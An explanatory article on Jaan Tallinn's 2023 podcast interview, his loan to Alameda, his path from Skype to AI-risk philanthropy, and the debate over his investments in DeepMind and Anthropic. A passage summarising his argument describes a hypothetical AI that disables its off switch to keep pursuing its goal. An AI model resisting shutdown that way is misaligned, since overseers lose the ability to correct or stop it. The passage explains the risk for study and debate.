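# Jaan Tallinn on The Logan Bartlett Show (July 2023): AI risk and investing in AI laboratories

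## What is this episode, and who is Jaan Tallinn?

On 7 July 2023 the venture investor Logan Bartlett released an 84-minute podcast interview with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet telephone service Skype. Since 2009 Tallinn has put much of his time and money into reducing existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. He focuses most on the danger from artificial intelligence. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two companies that build AI. According to the episode's published notes, he explains why he invests in AI while thinking it so dangerous.

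People in the field call such companies frontier laboratories because they train the most capable AI models of their time. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, another podcast interview with Tallinn, applies the label to both DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of the other terms come from venture capital, Bartlett's field. He works at Redpoint Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm that manages about $6 billion, and makes the show for founders and investors. A young company raises money in rounds, selling part of itself each time, and investors call the first large round of venture investment the Series A.

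### How the 84 minutes divide

The interview is episode 72 of The Logan Bartlett Show, which some directories list as Cartoon Avatars. The directory entry for Cartoon Avatars' *Jaan Tallinn (Co-Founder, Skype) on Lessons from Skype* (2023) gives a running time of 1:23:57 and a date that fell on a Friday, the show's regular release day. One directory's web address for the episode contains a different title, about the probability of surviving AI. The title shown to listeners mentions Skype, "Giving SBF $100M" and investing. SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had collapsed eight months earlier.

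The timestamps in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Jaan Tallinn (Co-Founder, Skype) on Lessons from Skype* suggest that the conversation had a different focus from the one in the title.

| Starts at | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:54 | Cryptocurrency and Sam Bankman-Fried | 7 minutes |
| 8:08 | Building Skype | 14 minutes |
| 22:15 | Meeting the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; two research institutes | 9 minutes |
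| 31:05 | Investing in AI companies; the sale of DeepMind | 15 minutes |
| 45:58 | AI risk, GPT-4, Tallinn's memo on AI safety, the odds of extinction | 36 minutes |
| 1:22:18 | A closing question about startups and investing | under 2 minutes |

AI risk, which the final title leaves out, took up about 43% of the running time. The longest topic, "The risk of artificial intelligence today", ran for almost 19 minutes. Bartlett's question about the percentage chance of extinction took a little over six minutes, about as long as the opening discussion of having "a seat at the table" as an investor.

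The notes can't establish much more than this, because they consist of a short description and fifteen timestamped headings, with no transcript. The headings give only questions or topics. At 1:16:00 Bartlett asked Tallinn how likely extinction was, but the notes don't show whether Tallinn gave a figure. The timestamps are also only a rough guide to how long the two spent on each topic, since a conversation can stray far from its heading.

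The producers also wrote the description without much care. They credit Tallinn with having "initiated the 6-month pause on AI", but no pause took place. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter in March 2023 asking for one. One heading merges that institute with a separate one in England. The producers also write that Tallinn believes "humans can not motivate AI", a phrase that matches nothing in his better-documented interviews, where he talks about keeping control of AI systems. Conversations with full transcripts are safer sources for his reasoning. One of the closest in date is The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, which the podcaster Nathan Labenz recorded with him in April 2023.

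Bartlett interviewed people with different views on AI risk throughout 2023. In April he spoke to an economist who doubts that AI will kill everyone, in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Robin Hanson (economist)* (2023). Yudkowsky, who thinks it very probably will, came on in May for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*. That episode lasted nearly three hours and eighteen minutes, and Bartlett raised the role of venture capitalists only in the last four minutes. Two months later, he spent a quarter of an hour on that subject with Tallinn, an investor who accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. Anthropic's chief executive followed on 6 October, in episode 82, Cartoon Avatars' *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). Bartlett asked Amodei too about a pause and the probability of catastrophe, and spent a minute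 and a half on FTX's investment in Anthropic.

### The loan to Alameda Research

In 2018, before FTX existed, Tallinn lent Bankman-Fried's trading firm somewhat more than $100 million on expensive terms.

The details come from Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022), which drew on documents and people familiar with the matter. Bankman-Fried had started the firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay and other members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to work out how money can do the most good. Investors outside the movement did not take the founders seriously, but two backers within it lent the firm money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, provided $6 million, and Tallinn provided $110 million worth of ether, the coin of the Ethereum network. The interest rate was 43%.

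Lending in ether was natural for Tallinn, who told Fortune that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). He said that converting it to cash for a donation would have meant a needless capital gains tax bill. In January 2018 he also gave 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, to Faculty AI, a London company in which he already held shares, to help pay for work on AI safety.

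Alameda needed dollars, so it sold Tallinn's coins. The price of ether fell during the sale, and Alameda had not adequately hedged against a drop. It lost $2.5 million on the conversion, according to internal documents described in Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022). Staff then lost track of $10 million worth of coins in transfers between exchanges. The price had dropped by the time they recovered the coins, which cost the firm at least $3 million. In total, Alameda lost about $20 million within a month.

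More than half of that went on borrowing costs. The documents list $9 million in interest to Tallinn and Ding and a $2.2 million fee that Alameda paid Tallinn up front. Bankman-Fried wrote that the interest had looked like "a small price to pay" when the firm could easily make 1% a day. The arrangement was a loan, so the heading in the show's notes, "Investing in SBF", is not quite right.

On 22 March 2018 Ding went to Alameda's offices in Berkeley and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their money. Alameda could not pay the interest it owed. Under a settlement, it returned about 80% of the loans and the lenders lowered the interest rate on the rest. Semafor presents this as backers turning on a badly run firm. Tallinn told the reporter by email that he had never heard of any mismanagement and that Bankman-Fried "seemed to have gotten other financing". In Semafor's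 account Ding confronted Bankman-Fried, so the account does not directly contradict Tallinn, but it fits poorly with the idea that Tallinn thought everything was in order.

Bartlett's notes advertise Tallinn's first impression of Bankman-Fried "in the Bahamas", but Alameda was working from California when it held the loan. Either the two men first met in person after Alameda received the loan, or the producers treated separate meetings as one.

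### From computer games to Skype

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia. He expected a bleak career in a scientific institute "trying to figure out how to kill more Americans", as he told Edge, a website that publishes long conversations with scientists, in about 2015, but the Soviet Union collapsed before that could happen. In 1989 he and some classmates wrote a simple action game and sold it in Sweden for about $5,000, a large sum in hard currency when the rouble was rapidly losing value. He studied physics and spent roughly a decade making computer games in Estonia with friends. They left the business when graphics cards arrived, because storytelling began to matter more than clever programming, and their strength was programming.

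Through their internet work, the Estonians met Niklas Zennström, a Swede, and Janus Friis, a Dane. They built the pair the back end of Kazaa, a program that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Kazaa was hugely popular and brought them, in Tallinn's words, "a bunch of legal trouble".

Skype grew out of the same technique. In late 2002 the team planned a network for sharing Wi-Fi, called Skyper, from "sky peer". They wanted to add existing voice-calling software as a reason to join, but none of the available programs they tried worked properly behind firewalls. Another problem was that the newest standard for internet calls was modelled roughly on email, so users couldn't call anyone until an internet provider had set up a server, and providers had little reason to do so before there were users. A peer-to-peer program avoids this problem because the users' own computers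 carry the network. The team wrote one and dropped the Wi-Fi idea.

Bartlett describes Tallinn as Skype's co-founder. Tallinn was one of seven people who received founding shares, but he calls Zennström and Friis the main founders. His biography for SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), describes him as "founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa". He sold his shares in September 2005, when eBay bought Skype for about $2.6 billion.

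### Yudkowsky's argument

He stayed at Skype after the sale. In 2009 the founders went to court against the private equity investors who were buying the company from eBay. This put Tallinn on the opposite side from his employer, and he couldn't do much of his daily work. While looking for something else important to do, he came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California who had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

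Tallinn's interest was caught by the claim that powerful AI will not turn out well unless somebody makes it so. He usually begins the argument with apes. Humans run the planet, and gorillas live or die by human decisions, because humans are more intelligent, not because they are faster or stronger. People are now building machines that may become more intelligent than they are. If that happens, control over the future could pass to the machines as it once passed to humans. The machines would not need to be malicious, because a system that is extremely good at steering the world towards a goal is dangerous whenever that goal differs even slightly from what people want.

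Engineers usually improve a technology by building a version, finding its faults and building a better one. Tallinn thinks this stops working once an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. A system that can model what its makers are doing can work out that they have an off switch, and almost any goal gives it a reason to disable the switch, since it will achieve nothing after being turned off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction anyway. Tallinn also thinks markets offer only limited protection. They reward technology that suits people, but this may fail once a technology is powerful enough, and it hardly operates at all in military work.

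Tallinn arranged to meet Yudkowsky in 2009 to test the argument in person, and sent money afterwards. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he "tried to poke at his arguments and didn't find any holes".

Kahn's profile traces the worry instead to Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind. That is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's own accounts, which have been consistent for more than a decade. In an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he said that Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. DeepMind had been founded only a year earlier, in 2010. When Tallinn invested in it, he already believed that such companies might be building something catastrophic.

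### Two institutes

Tallinn thought money was the smaller part of what he could offer. He describes himself as a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and he looked for the field where one more person would make the most difference. Inequality and global warming were serious problems, but he expected to have no noticeable effect on them. Few people were working on existential risk, and they had trouble getting a hearing. Tallinn could get one because he had helped build Skype, so he put the arguments in his own words and presented them to people who wanted a known name behind such claims.

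Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in 2011. In an article excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Price recalled that Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. The announcement from the University of Cambridge gives a slightly different version, in which Tallinn thought the AI accident was the more likely death, but only "in his pessimistic moments". Price was struck that someone so firmly grounded in the industry took the matter seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, and in 2012 the three founded CSER at Cambridge.

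The centre's remit includes biotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Tallinn distinguishes natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from those that people create. Humanity has always lived with the natural dangers, and they are not obviously growing, whereas the technological ones grow as tools become more powerful. He wanted more research on other technologies like LA-602, a Manhattan Project report in which physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere.

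Tallinn's second institute, the Future of Life Institute, began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported that he spoke at its launch in May 2014, on a panel chaired by the actor Alan Alda. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists the other founders as the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute makes grants, lobbies governments and does educational work, which is how it came to publish the 2023 letter.

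Tallinn told Labenz that he was already a bit of an investor at the time, and thought his Skype reputation might also help him get access to the companies whose work worried him.

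## Why did Tallinn invest in DeepMind and Anthropic?

Tallinn wanted to displace less careful investors and to have a say in what the companies did. He stated the first aim ten weeks before Bartlett's episode came out, in an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." The notes to The Logan Bartlett Show describe the second as "Having a seat at the table by investing in artificial intelligence". In the spring of 2024, Tallinn said on the Manifold podcast that people often asked why someone afraid of AI would invest in it. He gave both reasons and added that his main constraint was not to accelerate the companies.

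Tallinn made all of these statements in 2023 or 2024, about a decade or more after he invested in DeepMind, so they may be tidier than his thinking was at the time.

### Displacing money and having a voice

Displacing money changes who owns a company. A startup raising a round offers a limited number of shares, and nobody else can buy the ones Tallinn takes. The startup raises the same amount of cash, but an owner who worries about safety replaces one who doesn't. This works even if Tallinn never speaks to the founders, but only if other investors would have bought the shares. If the round would have fallen short without him, his money just gives the company more to spend.

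Tallinn wanted a seat at the table, meaning access to founders and boards. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he invested in companies doing fundamental AI research "not to make money, but to have some kind of influence" over what happened inside them. He sees these investments, about half a dozen among nearly 180 startups, as close to his philanthropy. They include Vicarious, which he backed at around the same time as DeepMind, and Conjecture, whose London office he likes to visit because he thinks its staff take the danger of AI more seriously than anyone else. A small team does most of his investing, but he makes the final decisions.

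To limit acceleration, Tallinn bought "just enough to have a voice" and avoided becoming a majority investor. A tiny stake can be enough for access, since a founder may still listen to him, but it displaces only a small amount of other money. Displacing more would take a larger investment, which his rule about acceleration discourages.

Tallinn had a pitch for founders that most venture investors couldn't match. Venture funds manage other people's money and have to answer to them, so they find it hard to walk away from a profit. Tallinn invests his own money, so he could tell founders that he would support them if they felt uneasy about something, and wouldn't, for example, push them into a defence contract. He said founders usually responded well.

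Tallinn's approach can't have worked every time, because the notes to Bartlett's episode list a passage of about four and a half minutes on "Having an entrepreneur say no to you". The producers don't name the entrepreneur. Founders with plenty of willing investors can choose among them, so Tallinn needed the founders' consent to displace other investors' money and to get the founders to listen to him.

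### The stake in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. Tallinn walked up to him at a conference, and the two eventually became friends.

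Hassabis had used a conference in much the same way. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, the journalist Hal Hodson describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at a summit near San Francisco because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel went on to supply £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. His reasons were very different from Tallinn's. In a talk a year earlier, Thiel had said he was less afraid of machines turning on people than of the explosion of machine intelligence taking too long to arrive.

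Tallinn's fund bought shares in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He did not take part in the first round, so describing him as one of DeepMind's original funders overstates his role.

Tallinn's 1% stake in DeepMind gave him a good deal of access. His biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* lists him as a former "investor director" of the company, meaning a board member who represents the investors. He said that becoming an investor in DeepMind, and then a board member, made it easier to get into other AI companies.

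It is less clear whether he displaced anyone. By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to a review on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. The reviewer writes that DeepMind gradually ran into uncomfortable funding constraints, but Hodson reports that it had plenty of cash when it sold itself. If money was tight when Tallinn bought in, his investment probably did more to increase DeepMind's budget than to keep another investor out.

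### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. A 1% stake would have been worth about $6 million. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%, but Tallinn joined in later rounds and presumably paid more per share.

The sale left Google as DeepMind's only shareholder. Tallinn no longer had the shares that had given him a say in the company, and an investor director would have had no outside investors to represent. He remained friends with Hassabis and said in 2023 that he met him on about every second trip to London. Any formal check on what Google did with the technology would have to come from the terms of the sale.

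Suleyman pressed hardest for such a check. BestHub's *Zuckerberg’s Two Mistakes That Let Google Snag DeepMind*, which retells part of Mallaby's book, describes him as demanding an independent oversight committee that would include scientists and philosophers. The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price* reports his explanation that DeepMind had to plan for success and that, if it succeeded, "we can't just have the Google founders using AGI for their own purposes".

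In negotiations with Google, Suleyman said that Thiel, Elon Musk and the investor Solina Chau were all behind DeepMind. He later admitted that this was a bluff, since they were not necessarily prepared to fight for its independence. He didn't mention Tallinn. Bartlett's notes set aside four minutes for "the process of the DeepMind sale and the ethics board", so Tallinn evidently had something to say about it, but his part in the negotiations is unclear.

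DeepMind's founders chose Google only partly out of concern for safety. Facebook had offered terms that would have made them richer, and Musk had also tried to buy the company. Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. BestHub emphasises how much Hassabis and Suleyman cared about safety, while the LessWrong reviewer thinks Hassabis mainly wanted the computing power that Google could credibly promise. These motives are compatible, but computing power speeds up AI research, and Tallinn was trying not to speed it up.

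### What became of the ethics board

According to press reports at the time of the sale, the board was to devise rules for how Google could and couldn't use DeepMind's technology. Hodson's account, five years later, describes a much stronger arrangement. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be developed, and Google could not take over the intellectual property unilaterally.

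It would be extraordinary for a buyer to sign such terms. The description comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. The companies had not published who was on the board. A second anonymous source told Hodson that all three founders were members, which would have given DeepMind strong influence but made the board less independent than the committee Suleyman had asked for.

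An early attempt to involve outsiders went badly. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard the laboratory's plans. They then helped launch OpenAI as a rival. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, that they had "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis had hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best researchers in a single team, as in the Manhattan Project, but the launch of a well-funded competitor ended that hope.

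DeepMind also had trouble with a separate panel it created to oversee its health care work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed at Bracken's request for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's head defended the panel's work. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health division, and gave partner hospitals three days' notice.

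DeepMind's managers kept seeking more independence for the whole laboratory. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. Suleyman had wanted outsiders so that Google's leaders could not decide alone how to use AGI, and this board gave him very little of what he asked for.

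### An offer to OpenAI

Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI. He met regularly with Dario Amodei, one of its leading figures, whom he knew through Yudkowsky's institute. According to Semafor, Tallinn put no money into OpenAI in the end.

Kahn wrote in 2020 that Tallinn was an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and draws on an interview with Tallinn about these investments. Tallinn also left OpenAI out when Labenz asked him to list the research companies he had invested in, though he said he couldn't recall every name. Kahn may have been referring to the offer. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no shares to sell, so paying for its safety research would have been closer to a donation. It might have given Tallinn access to the staff, but it could not have displaced another shareholder.

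### Leading Anthropic's first large round

During the pandemic Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and he got in touch immediately. He wouldn't tell Semafor what they discussed. People familiar with the matter said that Amodei and his colleagues were leaving partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety.

The new company, Anthropic, announced a Series A of $124 million on 28 May 2021, with Tallinn as lead investor. The announcement (Anthropic 2021) names four other backers: James McClave, Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz was a major funder of effective altruist causes, so the round suited someone who wanted shares to go to people who cared about safety. But his participation also makes it harder to identify any investor indifferent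 to safety whom Tallinn was keeping out.

Tallinn told Manifold in 2024 that he was "always like a small investor", which is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's $124 million round. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms, and often puts in the largest amount. Anthropic did not publish Tallinn's share. Semafor puts his total spending on more than 100 startups at over $100 million, so other investors may well have supplied much of the $124 million. Even so, leading the round was a bigger commitment than buying 1% of DeepMind.

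Anthropic also planned to spend the money on the kind of work that worried him. Members of its team had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. In its announcement, Anthropic promised "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that people could steer and understand. Amodei expected to concentrate on research at first, but he also wanted to build and deploy more capable systems.

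Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a laboratory focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". The word usually refers to the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. He meant that another strong competitor could make everybody move faster, even if it was more careful than the rest.

Something like this may have happened in 2022. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Tallinn says Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, to work on safety. If both accounts are right, Anthropic put pressure on a rival without releasing anything.

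Tallinn had sat on DeepMind's board, but he didn't take a seat on Anthropic's. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join instead. Muehlhauser was a former executive director of Yudkowsky's institute and by 2023 worked at Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist grant-maker. Tallinn said he had been looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Directors can question managers and vote on major decisions, so one who shared Tallinn's concerns could give them more weight than he could by talking to the company occasionally as an investor.

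He didn't expect much from those conversations. When Manifold's host, Steve Hsu, asked whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try "because that wouldn't work". Although he had told Semafor that his original plan had failed, he was still investing in AI companies in 2024 whenever he saw a chance to make a group safer.

### FTX's later purchase

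Neither Sam Bankman-Fried nor FTX took part in the round that Tallinn led, although Bankman-Fried is sometimes listed among Anthropic's first backers. FTX invested later, buying $500 million worth of shares in the $580 million Series B that Anthropic announced in 2022. Bankman-Fried was the lead investor in that round, and Anthropic had around 40 employees by then.

Tallinn also took part in the Series B, four years after his loan to Alameda, so he and Bankman-Fried both invested in Anthropic, but on different terms. Bankman-Fried's firm, FTX, supplied four times as much money as the whole Series A but received only non-voting shares.

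## Is it reasonable to fund a laboratory you think is dangerous?

In 2025, Tallinn defended his investments in detail in comments on the forum LessWrong, replying to a critic of Anthropic who had listed him among the wealthy backers who helped the company get started. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He was open to changing it, but said any improvement had to account for three things. The first was that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so a company like Anthropic would exist without him. The second was that the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth, and the third was that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly.

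The argument depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if he had not invested.

### Would someone else have paid?

Tallinn thinks that without him, venture funds would probably have financed Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He said his critics are wrong to imply, as they usually do, that AI would have come much more slowly without his money.

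The critic answered that Anthropic would have had a harder start if Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had both stayed out of the Series A. Other people worried about AI might then have turned against the company, which recruited heavily among them. In a separate LessWrong discussion, another commenter argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to endorse it. On this view, the endorsement helped the company more than the money did, and early investors mattered far more than later ones.

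Tallinn disagreed about the money, saying the founders would have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better valuation. He found it plausible that sympathetic investors had helped with the first hires, but he wasn't sure. As he understood it, the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. The critic came to agree that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

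Tallinn is probably right about the cash, but his explanation weakens the conclusion he draws from it. If the founders wanted to avoid venture capital, a dollar from him was worth more to them than a dollar from a fund. That supports his claim to have displaced profit-minded investors. It also means his refusal would have cost the company something, even with the round full. Anthropic does seem to have looked for investors like him. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article, Amodei was seeking investors in early 2021 and Tallinn was among those he approached. (In Semafor's account Tallinn made contact first.)

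### How small is a small investor?

Tallinn's 2024 statement that he is always a small investor may well be true of the share he owned. Anthropic's first round valued the company at $1 billion, according to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, who was invited to take part. At that price, the $124 million raised bought 11 or 12% of the company, so Tallinn would have been a minority shareholder even if he had supplied all of it.

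How much Tallinn accelerated AI development depends less on his share of Anthropic than on his share of the money it had to spend. He led the funding round that paid for the company's first large experiments. That sum is small compared with what Anthropic has raised since, but it was most of the money the company had at the time.

The rule about staying small is also hard to reconcile with his first premise. If somebody else would have supplied the money, a bigger investment from Tallinn would displace more of other investors' money without speeding Anthropic up. Holding back makes sense only if he suspects that some of his money adds to the total. That suspicion is sensible, but then he can't treat the company's growth as wholly independent of him.

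### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his investments gave him too little influence. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's open letter from March. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He complained that people in the laboratories worried privately but avoided public steps to deal with the problem.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. In a statement, Anthropic called it helpful that people were starting to debate ways of making AI safer. The policy explains why Anthropic did not sign the letter, but a company that agreed with the letter could still have stopped training or called for a halt in its own name.

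The letter was a hard test of an investor's influence because it asked laboratories to suspend the work that their backers were paying for, and Google had recently put $300 million into Anthropic. A minority shareholder who couldn't persuade a laboratory to pause might still persuade it on smaller matters. Tallinn went on to call Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. Semafor's examples of its concern for safety include holding back its chatbot and working on Constitutional AI, a method of constraining a model with written instructions.

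It is hard to give Tallinn credit for any of this. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI partly over safety before Tallinn invested, so they might have made the same choices with different shareholders. Tallinn excuses his investment by saying that Anthropic would have existed anyway. By the same standard, he can't count careful behaviour that would have happened anyway as a benefit of investing. In the Semafor interview he doubted whether Anthropic should be doing such dangerous work, and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

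### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. His view of Amodei came from a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute", which he thought it bad manners to discuss publicly until 2023, when it was mostly of historical interest. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company, and he didn't want to be personally involved in something he believed made catastrophe more likely.

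Anthropic had invited several people from the effective altruist and rationalist communities to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implied approval. He also considered a kinder explanation, that the company wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, investors like him would have owned their shares through a separate holding vehicle, whose manager would have cast all the votes and was not known for worrying much about AI. Anthropic told him that this arrangement was common among startups, which he thought was correct but not reassuring. Investing would therefore have given Dai little influence over the company, though Tallinn, as lead investor, had more reason to expect some.

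Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback. It had made him hesitate in 2021, and he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Still, it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest, though he acknowledged that a difference might yet become apparent.

Another LessWrong user told Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that the investment wasn't an endorsement. The commenter who had stressed Anthropic's early recruiting doubted this would work. He argued that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds and that shareholders face strong financial and social pressure to keep quiet.

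In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that AI was now helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop", as Dina reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026). A halt could considerably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, so this is decent evidence that owning them hasn't stopped him from speaking out. It doesn't settle whether a company would sell shares to an open critic, because both of the Anthropic funding rounds he is known to have joined came before he criticised the company in Semafor.

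Owning shares may also make his warnings less persuasive. Dina notes that some critics regard stark predictions about AI as hype for the product, and that charge is easier to make against a shareholder than against Dai.

### A worked example

One inequality can hold most of these considerations. Investing pays if

B > (1 − q)H + S

Here q is the chance that the round fills without the investor, and H is the harm done by the laboratory's existence. B is the good the investor does with the returns and any influence, and S is the harm done by signalling approval. The investor's money brings the laboratory into existence only if the round would otherwise have failed. The probability of that is 1 − q, so the expected harm from adding the money is (1 − q)H.

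The numbers below are invented. Suppose H is 100, B is 15 and S is 5, all in the same units of harm or good.

| Chance the round fills anyway (q) | (1 − q)H | Total cost with S added | Is B = 15 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 0.90 | 10 | 15 | Exactly even |
| 0.95 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

In the last row, another investor is certain to step in, so the money itself does no harm. The signal still does harm (S = 5), because it depends on this investor's name and an ordinary venture fund would not send it. If S were 20, investing would be a mistake even at q = 1. Dai could therefore accept everything Tallinn believes about fundraising and still be right to refuse to invest.

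The answer also depends heavily on H. If H were 10,000 and nothing else changed, the investor would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the round would fill. Somebody who thinks a laboratory could help cause human extinction might reasonably put H that high. But if donations reduce the same risk, B should be larger too, so pointing to how bad extinction would be isn't enough to refute Tallinn.

The model is also crude because a laboratory that fails to fill its first round might still start a year later, or with half the staff. H should then cover only the harm of starting sooner or with more staff.

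The inequality leaves out two of Dai's reasons. The first is conflict of interest, which biases the estimates used in the calculation because a shareholder has a motive to overestimate both q and B. The second is that if taking part in a harmful project is wrong in itself, the certainty that somebody else would do it is no excuse. This second objection has little force for a consequentialist like Tallinn, but it could be decisive for someone with a different view of ethics.

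Tallinn is less sure about results than his three premises might suggest. The critic asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the extra competition that came with the companies. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question and complained that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that he hates not knowing whether his actions do good or harm. He said that in fields other than AI, people almost never worry that a startup might be bad for the world, and he thinks this habit is the main reason so many venture capitalists dismiss the danger of AI.

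### One decision or a policy?

Tallinn conceded that his critics have a fair point when one considers what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same rule. The inequality covers only one investor's decision.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that ten people could each lead the round, which needs only one of them. Each knows about the other nine, puts q at 0.95 and concludes that investing does more good than harm. But if all ten refused, the chance of filling the round might drop to 0.60. Judged as a shared policy, investing would then carry 40 in expected harm plus 5 for the signal, against a benefit of 15, so all ten can reason correctly about their own choices and together produce a result that none of them wants.

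The formal version of this idea is functional decision theory, under which people should choose, roughly, as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn said he used the name loosely, for thinking about policies and the kinds of people who might follow them. He gave Dai's refusal as an example and said his own policy of investing already resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

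Dai declined the compliment, saying that he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and had relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn thinks the argument is fair even though he invested, but Dai, who refused to, rejects it. Dai doubted that one person's decision is as strong a guide to another's as the theory requires, because people differ in their tolerance for risk, moral views, attitudes to giving money away and trust in particular founders. He suspected that if anyone worked out the mathematics for human beings, the group a person is really choosing for would be tiny, perhaps little more than copies of that person in other universes.

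Dai's doubt seems right, but the case against Tallinn doesn't depend on the theory. The possible investors moved in the same circles and took one another's advice. If Tallinn had refused and explained why, he might have persuaded some of the others, and q would have been lower than it looked to him on his own. The critic wanted something similar, a joint decision not to help start another such company. He accepted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and that the community would have lost its influence there and its returns.

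### Gains that cannot be sold

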